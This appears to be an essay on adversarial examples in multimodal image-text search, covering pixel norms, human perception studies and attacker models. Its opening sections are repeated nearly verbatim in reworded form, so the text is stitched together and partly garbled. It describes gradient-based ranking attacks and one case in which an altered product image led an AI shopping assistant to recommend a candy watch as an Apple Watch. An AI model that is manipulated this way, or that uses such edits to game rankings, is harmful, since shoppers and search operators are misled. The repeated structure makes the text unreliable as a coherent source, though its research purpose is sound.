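# Why imperceptible pixel changes are easier to find than imperceptible text edits, and what this means for image-text search

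## Image search, text search and the claim to be tested

An adversarial edit is a change to an input that makes a machine-learning model err but doesn't change how people read or see the input. The idea comes from work on photographs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a neural network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest pixel change that would produce a wrong label. They found one for every image they tried, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals. In one set of examples, the network labelled every altered picture as an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

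A search system ranks items instead of labelling them. It orders a stored collection of items, called an index, against each query, so an adversarial edit moves an item up or down the results. People have always tried to do this to text search by cruder means, such as filling a page with popular words. Many systems now search photographs and text together. This has raised the reasonable-sounding worry that an index with images should be easier to manipulate than one with only text, because people can alter a photograph without anyone noticing, while any reader can see most changes to a text.

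### How a search system ranks its items

Keyword search, the older method, relies on an inverted index, which the survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes as a mapping from terms to their locations in documents. For the query "red bicycle", the system looks up both words, collects the documents that contain at least one, and scores them, usually by how often each word occurs and how rare it is elsewhere. An advertisement that reads "used bike for sale" contains neither word, so the system misses it. It also misses a photograph unless someone has given it a caption or tags. Image search used to depend on such labels, as Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) note in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*.

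Embedding search compares vectors instead of words. A model turns each image or text into a vector, called its embedding, and training arranges these vectors so that similar items lie close together. For example, a model whose embeddings have only two numbers might turn the query "red bicycle" into (0.6, 0.8) (the values here are invented). To compare the query with each item, the system multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is the cosine similarity, cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖), which equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way. All the vectors below have length 1, so the division changes nothing.

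| Item in the index | Embedding | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a red bicycle | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |
| Text: "used bike for sale" | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 |
| Photo of a teapot | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.00 |

If the system returns two results, the searcher gets the bicycle photo and the advertisement, even though the advertisement shares no word with the query. If the teapot's seller alters the photo so that its embedding moves to (0.28, 0.96), its similarity to the query rises to about 0.94 and the teapot takes second place from the advertisement, though people still see a teapot in the photo. Such attacks are often scored by success at k, the share of targeted queries for which the attacker's item appears among the first k results. Because the teapot ranks second, this attack succeeds at k = 2 but not at k = 1.

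Search in which a text query can return images, or an image query can return text, is called multimodal retrieval. The embedding approach to it goes back to CLIP, the model introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and compares their outputs by cosine similarity. Companies now sell models for this kind of search. AWS described one in *Announcing Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings* (2025), and some months later Choi and Duerig (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, announced a similar Google model, which maps text, images, video, audio and documents into one embedding space. In a technical report also titled *Gemini Embedding 2*, Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that Google's model computes a sequence of vectors for each input, averages them, and projects the average to an embedding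 of 3,072 numbers.

Embedding search also works on text alone. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024), a study of attacks on such systems, describes the same procedure with passages in place of photographs. A text-only index can therefore use either keywords or embeddings. Switching from keywords to embeddings changes a system's exposure to attack even before the index holds any images, so that change should not be attributed to the images. The fair comparison for an image index is a text index that also uses embeddings.

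### Pixels, tokens and what the attacker knows

The model receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers, and each can be raised or lowered by a very small amount. The gradient gives the rate at which the model's score changes as each number changes. One calculation produces the whole gradient, so an attacker learns at once which numbers to raise and which to lower.

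Text reaches the model as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a single character. An attacker can't change the token "bicycle" slightly. They have to replace it with another whole token, perhaps "tricycle", and a reader can see the change. Gradients can still help the attacker choose which replacement to try. Ben-Tov and Sharif based their attack on this use of gradients, but they also describe adversarial text as harder to produce than adversarial images.

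Researchers measure the size of an image edit with a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. A perturbation budget, written epsilon, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. It is usually given as a fraction of 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most eight steps.

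An edit is imperceptible when a person who views the item under stated conditions does not notice it, so these norms alone cannot establish that a change is imperceptible. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of shifting a picture sideways by one pixel, which people barely notice but which is a large change under any of these norms for most images. Counting changes is even less useful for predicting what people will notice in text. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, a researcher's account of work with human readers, gives the example of "mov1e" for "movie", a one-character change that readers easily notice. It also describes a survey in which 378 people identified the altered words about half the time, though the methods used to alter the texts predate today's fluent language models.

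Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker lacks them, and must either send many trial inputs to the system and watch the response, or compute the edit on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that transfer varied widely among six small models trained to read handwritten digits. Edits computed for one model produced error rates of 2% to 87% in the others. White-box access is plausible because many working search systems run on public models.

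### An attacker with one item and no control over the query

In retrieval, the attacker usually controls only their own item. A shop can hardly photograph its whole catalogue, so it uses pictures from its suppliers, and *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2020) points out that a supplier may be the attacker. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) places such a seller in an open catalogue that shoppers search with free-form text, so the seller chooses the photo but not the query.

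*Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020) formalizes this situation as a candidate attack. The attacker takes one item and a set of queries, and adds a change to the item, with an L-infinity norm of at most epsilon, so that the item's rank rises (or falls) for all of those queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif's text attacker is in much the same position, able to insert a few passages, for example one for every 100,000 already in the index, but unable to read the rest of the index, change the model or type the query.

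Ben-Tov and Sharif distinguish three attackers by what they know about the queries. The first has the exact queries, the second knows only their subject, and the third knows almost nothing and targets all queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif focus on the second, because someone promoting a product or spreading a rumour generally has an audience in mind. An item that ranks high for almost every query is called a hub, and its embedding lies close to those of very many unrelated queries.

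The commercial motive is mostly to rank high, but some attackers want an item to stay hidden. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to stop an automated system, in effect a search engine, from matching the stream to the original.

### Who looks at the item

The pirate's case also shows why an attack does not always have to be invisible. The stream's viewers want the pirate to succeed and will put up with odd cropping or a thick border, so the pirate only has to keep the match watchable.

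Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by how much freedom they have. Under the strictest rule, the attacker receives an item that someone else chose and may change it only in ways a person could not detect. A looser rule allows visible changes as long as the content survives, so a picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person. Under still looser rules, the attacker may submit anything that looks like a genuine input, or anything that carries the required content, such as an advertisement. Under the loosest rule, the attacker may submit anything. Which rule applies to a search index depends on who looks at the item, and there are three main possibilities.

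A moderator may check uploads and reject the suspicious ones. The moderator normally has no original to compare an upload with, so the edit only has to avoid looking strange, not be indistinguishable from the original. This is easier with images than with text. A little grain in a product photo looks like the result of a cheap camera, but a string of unrelated words at the end of a product description looks wrong even to someone who has never seen the description.

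The searcher sees the item next to the query and the other results, so a teapot among bicycles looks out of place however subtle the changes to its pixels are. The searcher notices the bad result but not its cause. This may be good enough for an advertiser who only wants people to see the picture. A seller who wants to make a sale will do better to target queries for which the item looks plausible, such as searches for a better brand of the same product.

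Sometimes a program reads the search results and no person looks at them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes an attack on an AI shopping assistant. The experimenters took a screenshot of Amazon's results for "smart watch" and replaced one product image with a picture of a candy watch, altered so that its embedding matched that of an Apple Watch. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, recommended the candy watch. The search engine had already ranked the results, so the attack affected only the assistant's choice among them. If the shopper acts on the recommendation without opening the picture, the attacker does not need to hide the edit. A text attacker in the same position could use a nonsense string, so images would have no advantage in stealth.

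Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where the attacker strictly needed an indistinguishable change and found no compelling example. Subtle changes could help attackers, for instance by giving them deniability or delaying detection, but attackers could also succeed without them. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) likewise treats norm-bounded edits as a tool for basic research and not as a model of real security problems. Catalogue search seems to fit this view fairly well, since a seller who dislikes the effect of an edit can start from a different photo. Finding many more imperceptible edits for images than for text therefore cannot by itself show that image indexes are more exposed.

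### Three claims and a test

The worry about image search runs together three claims that may be true or false separately:

1. Images have more adversarial edits that people fail to notice than texts do.
2. Those edits cost the attacker less to find.
3. Rankings of images are therefore easier to manipulate than rankings of texts.

With a budget of 8/255, each of the 150,528 values in a small photo can take up to 17 settings, so the number of possible variants can have more than 185,000 digits. Finding out how many of these variants people would miss requires experiments with viewers, and how many would fool a given model is a separate question. Text can also be edited invisibly, because some characters change the model's input without changing the display.

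The effort an attack takes is easier to measure. Researchers can count the gradient computations, trial queries or hours of computing needed to produce the same effect on the same model. The claim about rankings is the one that matters to the operator of a search system, and it does not follow from the other two, because an item has to beat its competitors in the index and a text attacker may use visible edits if no one is checking.

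Zhang and colleagues come close to asserting all three. They write that because images and audio are continuous inputs, an attacker can avoid the awkward phrasing that exposes text attacks, which makes the attack both more effective and harder to detect. However, their experiments alter images and audio, and they take the comparison with text from other papers. Their attacker may change every pixel a little but must leave the picture recognisable, while Ben-Tov and Sharif's attacker keeps a fixed message and appends a string that can be gibberish. These attackers have such different freedoms that we can learn little from their success rates about which medium is weaker.

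Adding images to a text index leaves any weaknesses of the texts in place, so some growth in total exposure is unsurprising. The claim that the combined index is "fundamentally" more exposed means that an attacker with one image achieves more than an attacker with one text, given the same viewers and the same measure of success, and that this gap persists when circumstances change. I think a test of the claim needs at least three such changes.

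## Image search, text search and the claim to be tested

An adversarial edit is a change to an input that makes a machine-learning model err while people still read or see the input as before. The idea comes from work on photographs by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they took images that a neural network labelled correctly and looked for the smallest pixel change that would produce a wrong label. They found a tiny change that worked for every image they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. In one set of examples, the network labelled all the altered images as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

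A search system ranks items instead of labelling them. For each query, it orders a stored collection of items, called an index, so an adversarial edit moves an item up or down the results. People have always tried to manipulate text search by cruder means, such as filling a page with popular words. Many systems now search photographs and text together, which has led to a plausible worry that an index containing images should be easier to manipulate than one containing only text, because a person can alter a photograph without anyone noticing, while any reader would notice most changes to a text.

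### How a search system ranks its items

Keyword search, the older method, relies on an inverted index, which *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), a survey, describes as a mapping from terms to their locations in documents. For the query "red bicycle", the system looks up both words, collects the documents that contain at least one of them, and scores them, usually by how often each word occurs in the document and how rare it is across the collection. It misses an advertisement that reads "used bike for sale" because the advertisement contains neither word. It can find a photograph only if someone has given it a caption or tags. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) points out that image search used to rely on such labels.

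Embedding search compares vectors instead of words. A model turns each image or text into a vector, called an embedding, and training arranges these vectors so that similar items lie close together. Suppose a model's embeddings have only two numbers and it turns the query "red bicycle" into (0.6, 0.8) (the values here are invented). The system then computes the cosine similarity between the query vector q and each item's vector p. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths: cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖). A value of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. All the vectors below have length 1, so the division changes nothing.

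| Item in the index | Embedding | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a red bicycle | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |
| Text: "used bike for sale" | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 |
| Photo of a teapot | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.00 |

If the system returns two results, the searcher gets the bicycle photo and the advertisement, even though the advertisement shares no word with the query. If the teapot's seller alters the photo so that its embedding moves to (0.28, 0.96), its similarity to the query rises to about 0.94 and it replaces the advertisement in second place, though people still see a teapot. A common score for such an attack is success at k, the share of targeted queries for which the attacker's item appears among the first k results. For this query, the attack succeeds at k = 2 but not at k = 1, because the bicycle photo still ranks first.

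The approach goes back to CLIP, a model introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and compares their outputs by cosine similarity. Companies now sell this kind of system. AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) described one, and some months later Choi and Duerig's *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026) announced a Google model that maps text, images, video, audio and documents into one embedding space. A technical report by Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026), also titled *Gemini Embedding 2*, explains that Google's model computes a sequence of vectors for each input, averages them, and projects the average to an embedding of 3,072 numbers. Search in which a text query can return images, or the reverse, is called multimodal retrieval.

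Embedding search also works on text alone. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, a study of attacks on such systems, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) describe the same procedure with passages in place of photographs. A text-only index can therefore use either keywords or embeddings. Moving from keywords to embeddings changes the system's exposure to attack even if the index contains no images. To avoid attributing that change to images, an image index should be compared with a text index that also uses embeddings.

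### Pixels, tokens and what the attacker knows

A model receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel, which makes 150,528 values. Each can be raised or lowered by a very small amount. The gradient lists how fast the model's score changes as each value changes. A single calculation gives the whole gradient, so an attacker learns which values to raise and which to lower.

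Text reaches the model as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a single character. An attacker can't change the token "bicycle" by a small amount and has to replace it with another whole token, perhaps "tricycle", which a reader can see. Gradients still give some guidance about which replacement to try. Ben-Tov and Sharif based their attack on this guidance, but they also describe adversarial text as harder to produce than adversarial images.

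Researchers measure the size of an image edit with a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. A perturbation budget, written epsilon, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. It is usually given as a fraction of 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

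An edit is imperceptible when a person who views the item under stated conditions does not notice it. The norms above do not measure whether people notice a change. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes an image shifted sideways by one pixel. People barely notice the shift, yet for most images it is a large change under any of these norms. Counting changes is even less helpful for text. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, a researcher's account of work with human readers, gives the example of "mov1e" for "movie", where only one character differs but everyone notices. In the survey it describes, 378 people picked out the altered words about half the time, though the texts came from methods older than today's fluent language models.

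Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker lacks them, and must either send many trial inputs to the system and observe the responses, or compute the edit on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Szegedy and colleagues observed transfer in 2013 among six small models that read handwritten digits, but it was very uneven. Edits computed for one model produced error rates from 2% to 87% in the others. White-box access is plausible because many working search systems run on public models.

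### An attacker with one item and no control over the query

In retrieval, the attacker usually controls only their own item. Shops take product photos from suppliers because photographing a whole catalogue themselves is impractical, and *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2020) concludes that a supplier may be the attacker. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) places the same seller in an open catalogue that shoppers search with free-form text, so the seller chooses the photo but not the query.

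*Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020) formalizes this situation as a candidate attack. The attacker changes one item to raise or lower its rank for a set of queries, keeping the L-infinity norm of the change within epsilon. Ben-Tov and Sharif's text attacker is in much the same position. It can insert a few passages, for example one for every 100,000 already in the index, but cannot read the rest of the index, change the model or type the query.

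Ben-Tov and Sharif distinguish three attackers by how much they know about the queries: one has the exact queries, one knows only their subject, and one knows almost nothing and targets all queries. They concentrate on the second, since someone promoting a product or spreading a rumour usually has an audience in mind. An item that ranks high for almost every query is called a hub. It ranks high because its embedding lies close to those of very many unrelated queries.

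The commercial motive is mostly to rank high, but some attackers want to keep an item hidden. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to stop an automated system from matching the stream to the original. That system is in effect a search engine, so the pirate wants the stream to rank last in its results.

### Who looks at the item

The pirate's case also shows why an attack does not always have to be invisible. Viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they will put up with odd cropping or a thick border as long as the match is still watchable.

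Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by how much freedom they have. Under the strictest rule, the attacker receives an item that someone else chose and may change it only in ways a person could not detect. A looser rule allows noticeable changes as long as the content survives, so a picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person. Under still looser rules, the attacker may submit anything that looks like a genuine input, or anything that carries the required content, such as an advertisement. The least restricted attacker may submit anything. Which rule applies to a search index depends on whether a moderator, the searcher or nobody looks at the item.

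A moderator may check uploads and reject the suspicious ones. The moderator normally has no original to compare them with, so an edit only has to avoid looking strange, which is a weaker requirement than being indistinguishable from the original. Image edits can meet this requirement more easily than text edits. A little grain in a product photo looks like the result of a cheap camera, whereas a string of unrelated words at the end of a product description looks wrong even to someone who has never seen the original.

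The searcher sees the item next to the query and the other results, so a teapot among bicycles looks odd even if the changes to its pixels are imperceptible. The searcher notices that the result is bad but not what caused it. This may be good enough for an advertiser who only wants people to see the picture. A seller who wants to make a sale will do better to target queries for which the item looks plausible, such as those for a better brand of the same product.

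Sometimes a program reads the search results instead of a person. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the experimenters took a screenshot of Amazon's results for "smart watch" and replaced one product image with a picture of a candy watch, altered so that its embedding matched that of an Apple Watch. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, acting as a shopping assistant, recommended the candy watch. This attack came after the search engine had ranked the results. If the shopper acts on the recommendation without opening the picture, the attacker doesn't need to hide the edit. A text attacker could then use a nonsense string just as freely, so the image attacker would gain nothing from being able to make a less noticeable edit.

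Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where the attacker strictly needed an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling example. Subtle changes could, for example, give an attacker deniability and delay detection, but an attacker who could not make them might still succeed by other means. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) likewise treats norm-bounded edits as a tool for basic research and not as a model of real security problems. This view seems to apply fairly well to catalogue search, since a seller who cannot get the right effect from one photo can start from another. Even if images allow far more imperceptible edits than text does, that alone does not show that image indexes are more exposed.

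### Three claims and a test

The worry about image search runs together three claims that may be true or false separately:

1. Images have more adversarial edits that people fail to notice than texts do.
2. Those edits cost the attacker less to find.
3. Rankings of images are therefore easier to manipulate than rankings of texts.

If each of the 150,528 values in a small photo can change by at most 8/255, each can take up to 17 settings, and the number of possible variants can have more than 185,000 digits. Only experiments with viewers and a model can show how many of these variants people would miss and how many would fool the model. Text has an added complication, because some characters change the model's input without changing what is displayed.

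The effort needed to find an edit is easier to measure, because researchers can count the gradient computations, trial queries or hours of computing needed for the same effect on the same model. The claim about rankings is what matters to whoever runs the search system, and it does not follow from unnoticed edits being easy to find. An edited item still has to outrank its competitors in the index, and if no one is checking, a text attacker can use visible edits.

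Zhang and colleagues come close to asserting the whole claim. They write that work on continuous inputs such as images and audio avoids the unnatural phrasing that gives text attacks away, and that this makes their attacks more effective and harder to detect. However, their experiments alter images and audio, and they take the comparison with text from other papers. Image and text attacks are also studied under different constraints. An image attacker may change every pixel slightly but must leave the picture recognisable, whereas Ben-Tov and Sharif's text attacker keeps a fixed message and appends a string that can be gibberish. Comparing the success rates of two such attacks therefore can't show which medium is more vulnerable.

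An index that adds images to its texts keeps any weaknesses the texts had and can add new ones, so some growth in total exposure is unsurprising. For image-text search to be "fundamentally more exposed" than text search, an attacker with one image must achieve more than an attacker with one text, given the same viewers and the same measure of success. The gap must also persist across models and levels of attacker knowledge, and after simple cleaning of the inputs.

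Zhang and colleagues computed an image edit on three models and tested it on a fourth, repeating this for four target models. The altered image ranked first for about 76% of queries on two of the targets and for well under 1% on the other two. The two vulnerable models have closely related image encoders. An attack is therefore much more likely to succeed if the attacker has the target model's parameters or correctly guesses its architecture.

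An operator can also clean every upload by recompressing, blurring or slightly distorting it, but this makes search less accurate. In the same study, the rate at which ordinary queries returned the right image first fell by an average of 14.1%. An attacker who prepared for the cleaning still took first place for 24.6% of queries, compared with 85.1% without cleaning. A fair comparison with text search should also include cleaning and an attacker who prepares for it. The operator of a text index may correct spelling, remove characters that do not display, or reject passages that a language model rates as improbable, and an attacker may write text to evade each of these defenses.

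## How large an edit can be before people notice it

An image edit can be too faint for anyone to see, but even the smallest text edit changes a whole symbol. Readers miss an edit to visible text when the new wording looks like something a person might have written anyway. Whether people notice an edit therefore depends mainly on how strong it is in an image and how plausible it is in text, so experimenters have had to ask volunteers different questions about the two.

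### What the eye misses in a picture

A just-noticeable difference is the smallest difference that a person can reliably detect. For brightness, it is roughly proportional to how bright the surroundings are. Under good conditions, people can tell apart two large plain patches that differ in brightness by 1 or 2%. Lowering a white pixel's value from 255 to 247 on an ordinary screen cuts its light by about 7%, so a large square of such pixels would be visible on a white page.

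Scattered single pixels are harder to see because the eye is less sensitive to very fine patterns. Their visibility therefore depends on the viewing distance and the size of the picture. If a picture 224 pixels wide appears as a thumbnail 2 cm across on a phone held 30 cm away, each degree of the viewer's visual field contains about 59 pixels. At that density, a person with normal eyesight can barely make out alternating black and white pixels, let alone pixels that differ by a few steps. The same picture may look grainy when it fills half a monitor.

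Texture also hides changes. Speckle that is obvious on a white background disappears in grass or gravel, because the eye struggles to pick out a weak pattern from a stronger one with similar detail. Vision scientists call this masking. Many catalogue photos show a product on plain white, where noise is easy to see, but an attacker can leave the background alone and put the whole edit into a knitted jumper or a patterned rug.

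### What a pixel budget measures

A pixel budget takes no account of any of this, since it allows the same change everywhere. Suppose that every one of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour photograph moves by exactly 8 steps. The L-infinity norm is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The L2 norm is 0.031 times the square root of 150,528, which is about 12.2. Engineers often use a third number, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the full brightness range with the typical change and expresses the result in decibels:

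20 × log₁₀(255 / 8) ≈ 30 dB

If every value moves by 16 steps, both norms double and the ratio falls to 20 × log₁₀(255 / 16), or about 24 dB. A higher ratio means a fainter edit, and halving the change adds 6 dB.

An edit's norms and peak signal-to-noise ratio don't depend on which pixel values change or whether they rise or fall. Raising every value by 8 steps makes the picture slightly brighter, which hardly anyone would notice without the original. Raising a random half of the values by 8 steps and lowering the rest by 8 makes the picture grainy, though the norms and the 30 dB ratio are the same.

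The one-pixel shift mentioned earlier shows how much norms can overstate a change, and *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point about slight rotations. If a picture's left half is black and its right half is white, no one would notice the boundary moving one pixel to the right. But this shift turns 224 white pixels black, which changes 672 values by the full 255 steps. The L-infinity norm is then as large as it can be, and the L2 norm is about 25.9, more than for 16-step noise over the whole picture.

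The opposite error is also possible. A small edit in the right place can change what a picture shows, so a model that ignores every change below a certain norm will ignore some that matter. The same paper mentions removing a few important edges as an example. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) made limited changes to 100 handwritten digits, intended to make people see a different digit while a model kept its old answer. Models trained to resist small perturbations agreed with people less often on these digits.

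*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several measures of image change with people's judgements, using changes about as small as a human inspector would face, and found that none of the measures fitted human perception. It tested the whole family of pixel norms and three alternatives: the structural similarity index, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern; the earth mover's distance, which measures how far brightness would have to move to turn one picture into the other; and the distance between a neural network's embeddings of the two pictures. In a smaller experiment, *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) had 20 people pick the five altered pictures that looked most like a source image. They largely agreed with each other, but their ranking differed from that of the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes.

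Pixel norms have remained standard largely out of habit. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used them in their attacks. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth did so on the assumption, without evidence, that the norms matched perception. A pixel-norm budget is still useful for repeating an experiment exactly.

### What viewers detect

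Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people recruited online to judge photographs of birds, one at a time. Each person saw five versions of each of ten photographs: the original and four altered with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. People almost always missed the smallest changes, but they spotted most of the pictures altered at 4/255 and more than 80% of those altered at 8/255. This suggests that 8/255, the budget that many experiments use, is often too large to count as imperceptible. But these viewers had a much easier task than a searcher, because they had studied a heavily altered example beforehand and saw each bird five times, so they could compare the versions from memory.

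*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) showed 26 volunteers pairs of face photographs side by side, and they had to say which picture was altered or that the two were the same. They performed at chance level at 4/255 and were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255. They did worse than Redgrave and Czajka's viewers, who didn't have the original beside the altered picture, even though having it there should make the task easier. The two experiments used different edits and photographs of different subjects, and those differences seem to have mattered more than the presence of the original.

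*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports even lower detection rates. Viewers sorted 50 pictures into altered and clean, knowing that some were altered. Half had been altered by M-Attack-V2, an attack on models that interpret both images and text. The viewers caught 42% of the altered pictures at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. They also mislabelled more of the clean pictures at the smaller budget, so some of the 27.4% were probably guesses. Across this test and the one with bird photographs, detection at 8/255 ranged from about a quarter to more than four fifths.

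Differences between attacks account for part of this range. The 2026 study also compared four attacks, all at 16/255, by showing ten people ten pictures from each. The viewers flagged 84% of the pictures from AnyAttack and 54% of those from SSA-CWA, but only about 30% of those from M-Attack-V2 and its predecessor. The experimenters told people that half of the 40 pictures were altered and asked them to choose 20, though all 40 were altered. The average therefore had to be 50%, so the percentages rank the attacks but don't measure how visible each one is.

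Placement matters even more for a patch, an edit confined to one small area. *IAP* (2025) tested a method that chooses a patch's position and pattern so that people are unlikely to see it. The study showed 28 people with a background in machine learning pairs of clean and altered pictures. Participants identified the altered picture in 4.2% of pairs when the patch came from this method and in 94.5% when it came from an ordinary method. Most participants already knew about adversarial examples, so inexperience does not explain the low figure.

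Some attacks have no pixel budget and instead make large changes meant to look natural, such as recolouring a wall. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) tested two such methods, one changing colours and the other textures. It measured how often viewers preferred the altered picture, with 0.5 as the ideal score. When an ordinary norm-limited attack was allowed to make changes as large as those of the new methods, its score dropped from 0.497 to 0.332. The colour method's score fell from 0.476 to 0.437 as its changes grew, which was not a significant difference. On this evidence, people hardly minded very large changes if the colours were plausible.

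A bigger study reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same colour method. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked 346 people to rate pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Each person saw 50 genuine and 50 altered pictures, drawn at random and shown without the original alongside. The colour method scored −1.67 on average, compared with 0.92 for genuine pictures. The other five attacks, three of which used modern image generators, also failed to pass as genuine. The least noticeable one scored −0.52, compared with 0.59 for genuine pictures, and fooled the target model on only about 8% of the pictures attempted.

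The choice of target model probably explains much of the disagreement. Fazlija and colleagues attacked a model trained to resist small pixel changes, which they suggest may have forced the attacks to make more obvious edits. They also suggest that earlier papers may have printed their most flattering examples. If the first explanation is right, an attacker who can fool a weak search model with edits nobody notices may need conspicuous ones to fool a stronger model.

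*SCOOTER* also sets a higher standard of proof than most of this research. A small study that finds no significant difference between the ratings of altered and genuine pictures may have had too few viewers to detect one. Fazlija and colleagues therefore count an attack as imperceptible only if a statistical test shows that the two average ratings are within 0.2 points of each other. By that standard, chance-level performance by 26 volunteers suggests that an edit is hard to notice but does not prove that it is invisible. Automatic scores can't replace viewers either. A combined score from eight common measures of image quality ranked the attack that people found most obvious as the best, and the one they found least obvious as second worst.

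### Edits that influence people who do not notice them

An edit that people can't see might still affect what they think a picture shows. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this with edits large enough to notice (32/255), but showed them only briefly. They computed the edits on ten neural networks, adding a layer that imitates how the eye blurs everything away from the centre of gaze. They then showed 38 people each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

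Sometimes people had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered so that the networks would call it a dog. People chose the label that the edit was aimed at more often than chance. When the right label was available, they made more mistakes on altered pictures than on pictures with the same pattern added upside down. Flipping the pattern keeps its size and graininess but breaks its match with the picture, so poor image quality alone can't explain the extra mistakes. The result was clear for pets and vegetables but weaker for spiders and snakes.

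These edits did not generally fool people who had time to look. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, therefore removed the time limit and used much smaller budgets, from 2 to 16 steps. (Their first experiment, with brief exposures, has the same number of participants as the 2018 study, split in the same way between the three pairs of labels. It looks like a new analysis of the same data, so it should not count as a second confirmation.)

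In three further experiments, each with nearly 400 people, viewers saw two almost identical versions of one picture and picked the one that looked more like a named object, such as a cat. In the strictest experiment, the picture might be an omelette, with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards a different object. If the edits had no effect, people would choose at random. With edits of 2 steps, they chose the version altered towards the named object 52% of the time. This bias was small but statistically reliable, and it grew as larger edits were allowed. A neural network that was not used to compute the edits chose the version altered towards the named object 85.3% of the time.

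The gap between 52% and 85.3% makes these edits useful to an attacker. When people only had to say what a single picture showed, they made few mistakes, even with edits of 16 steps. However, the experiments found that the visual system responds slightly to edits that people would probably dismiss as noise, so an "imperceptible" edit can still have some effect on them.

### Three questions about a text edit

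Because a reader can see any changed word, the question "is the change visible?" is of little use for text unless we also say what the reader is comparing it with. It helps to ask separately whether a reader notices that something has changed, whether the meaning survives, and whether the text looks natural. The answers can differ, as these invented edits to the product description "Now available in red" show:

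| Edited text | Noticed without the original? | Meaning kept? | Looks natural? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Now avai1able in red" | Probably | Yes | No |
| "Not available in red" | No | No | Yes |
| "Currently available in red" | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two edits each change a single character, but one leaves an obvious error and the other reverses the meaning without any visible sign of tampering. The third replaces a whole word, and it is the only one that would work for an attacker who needs the description to stay accurate and look normal.

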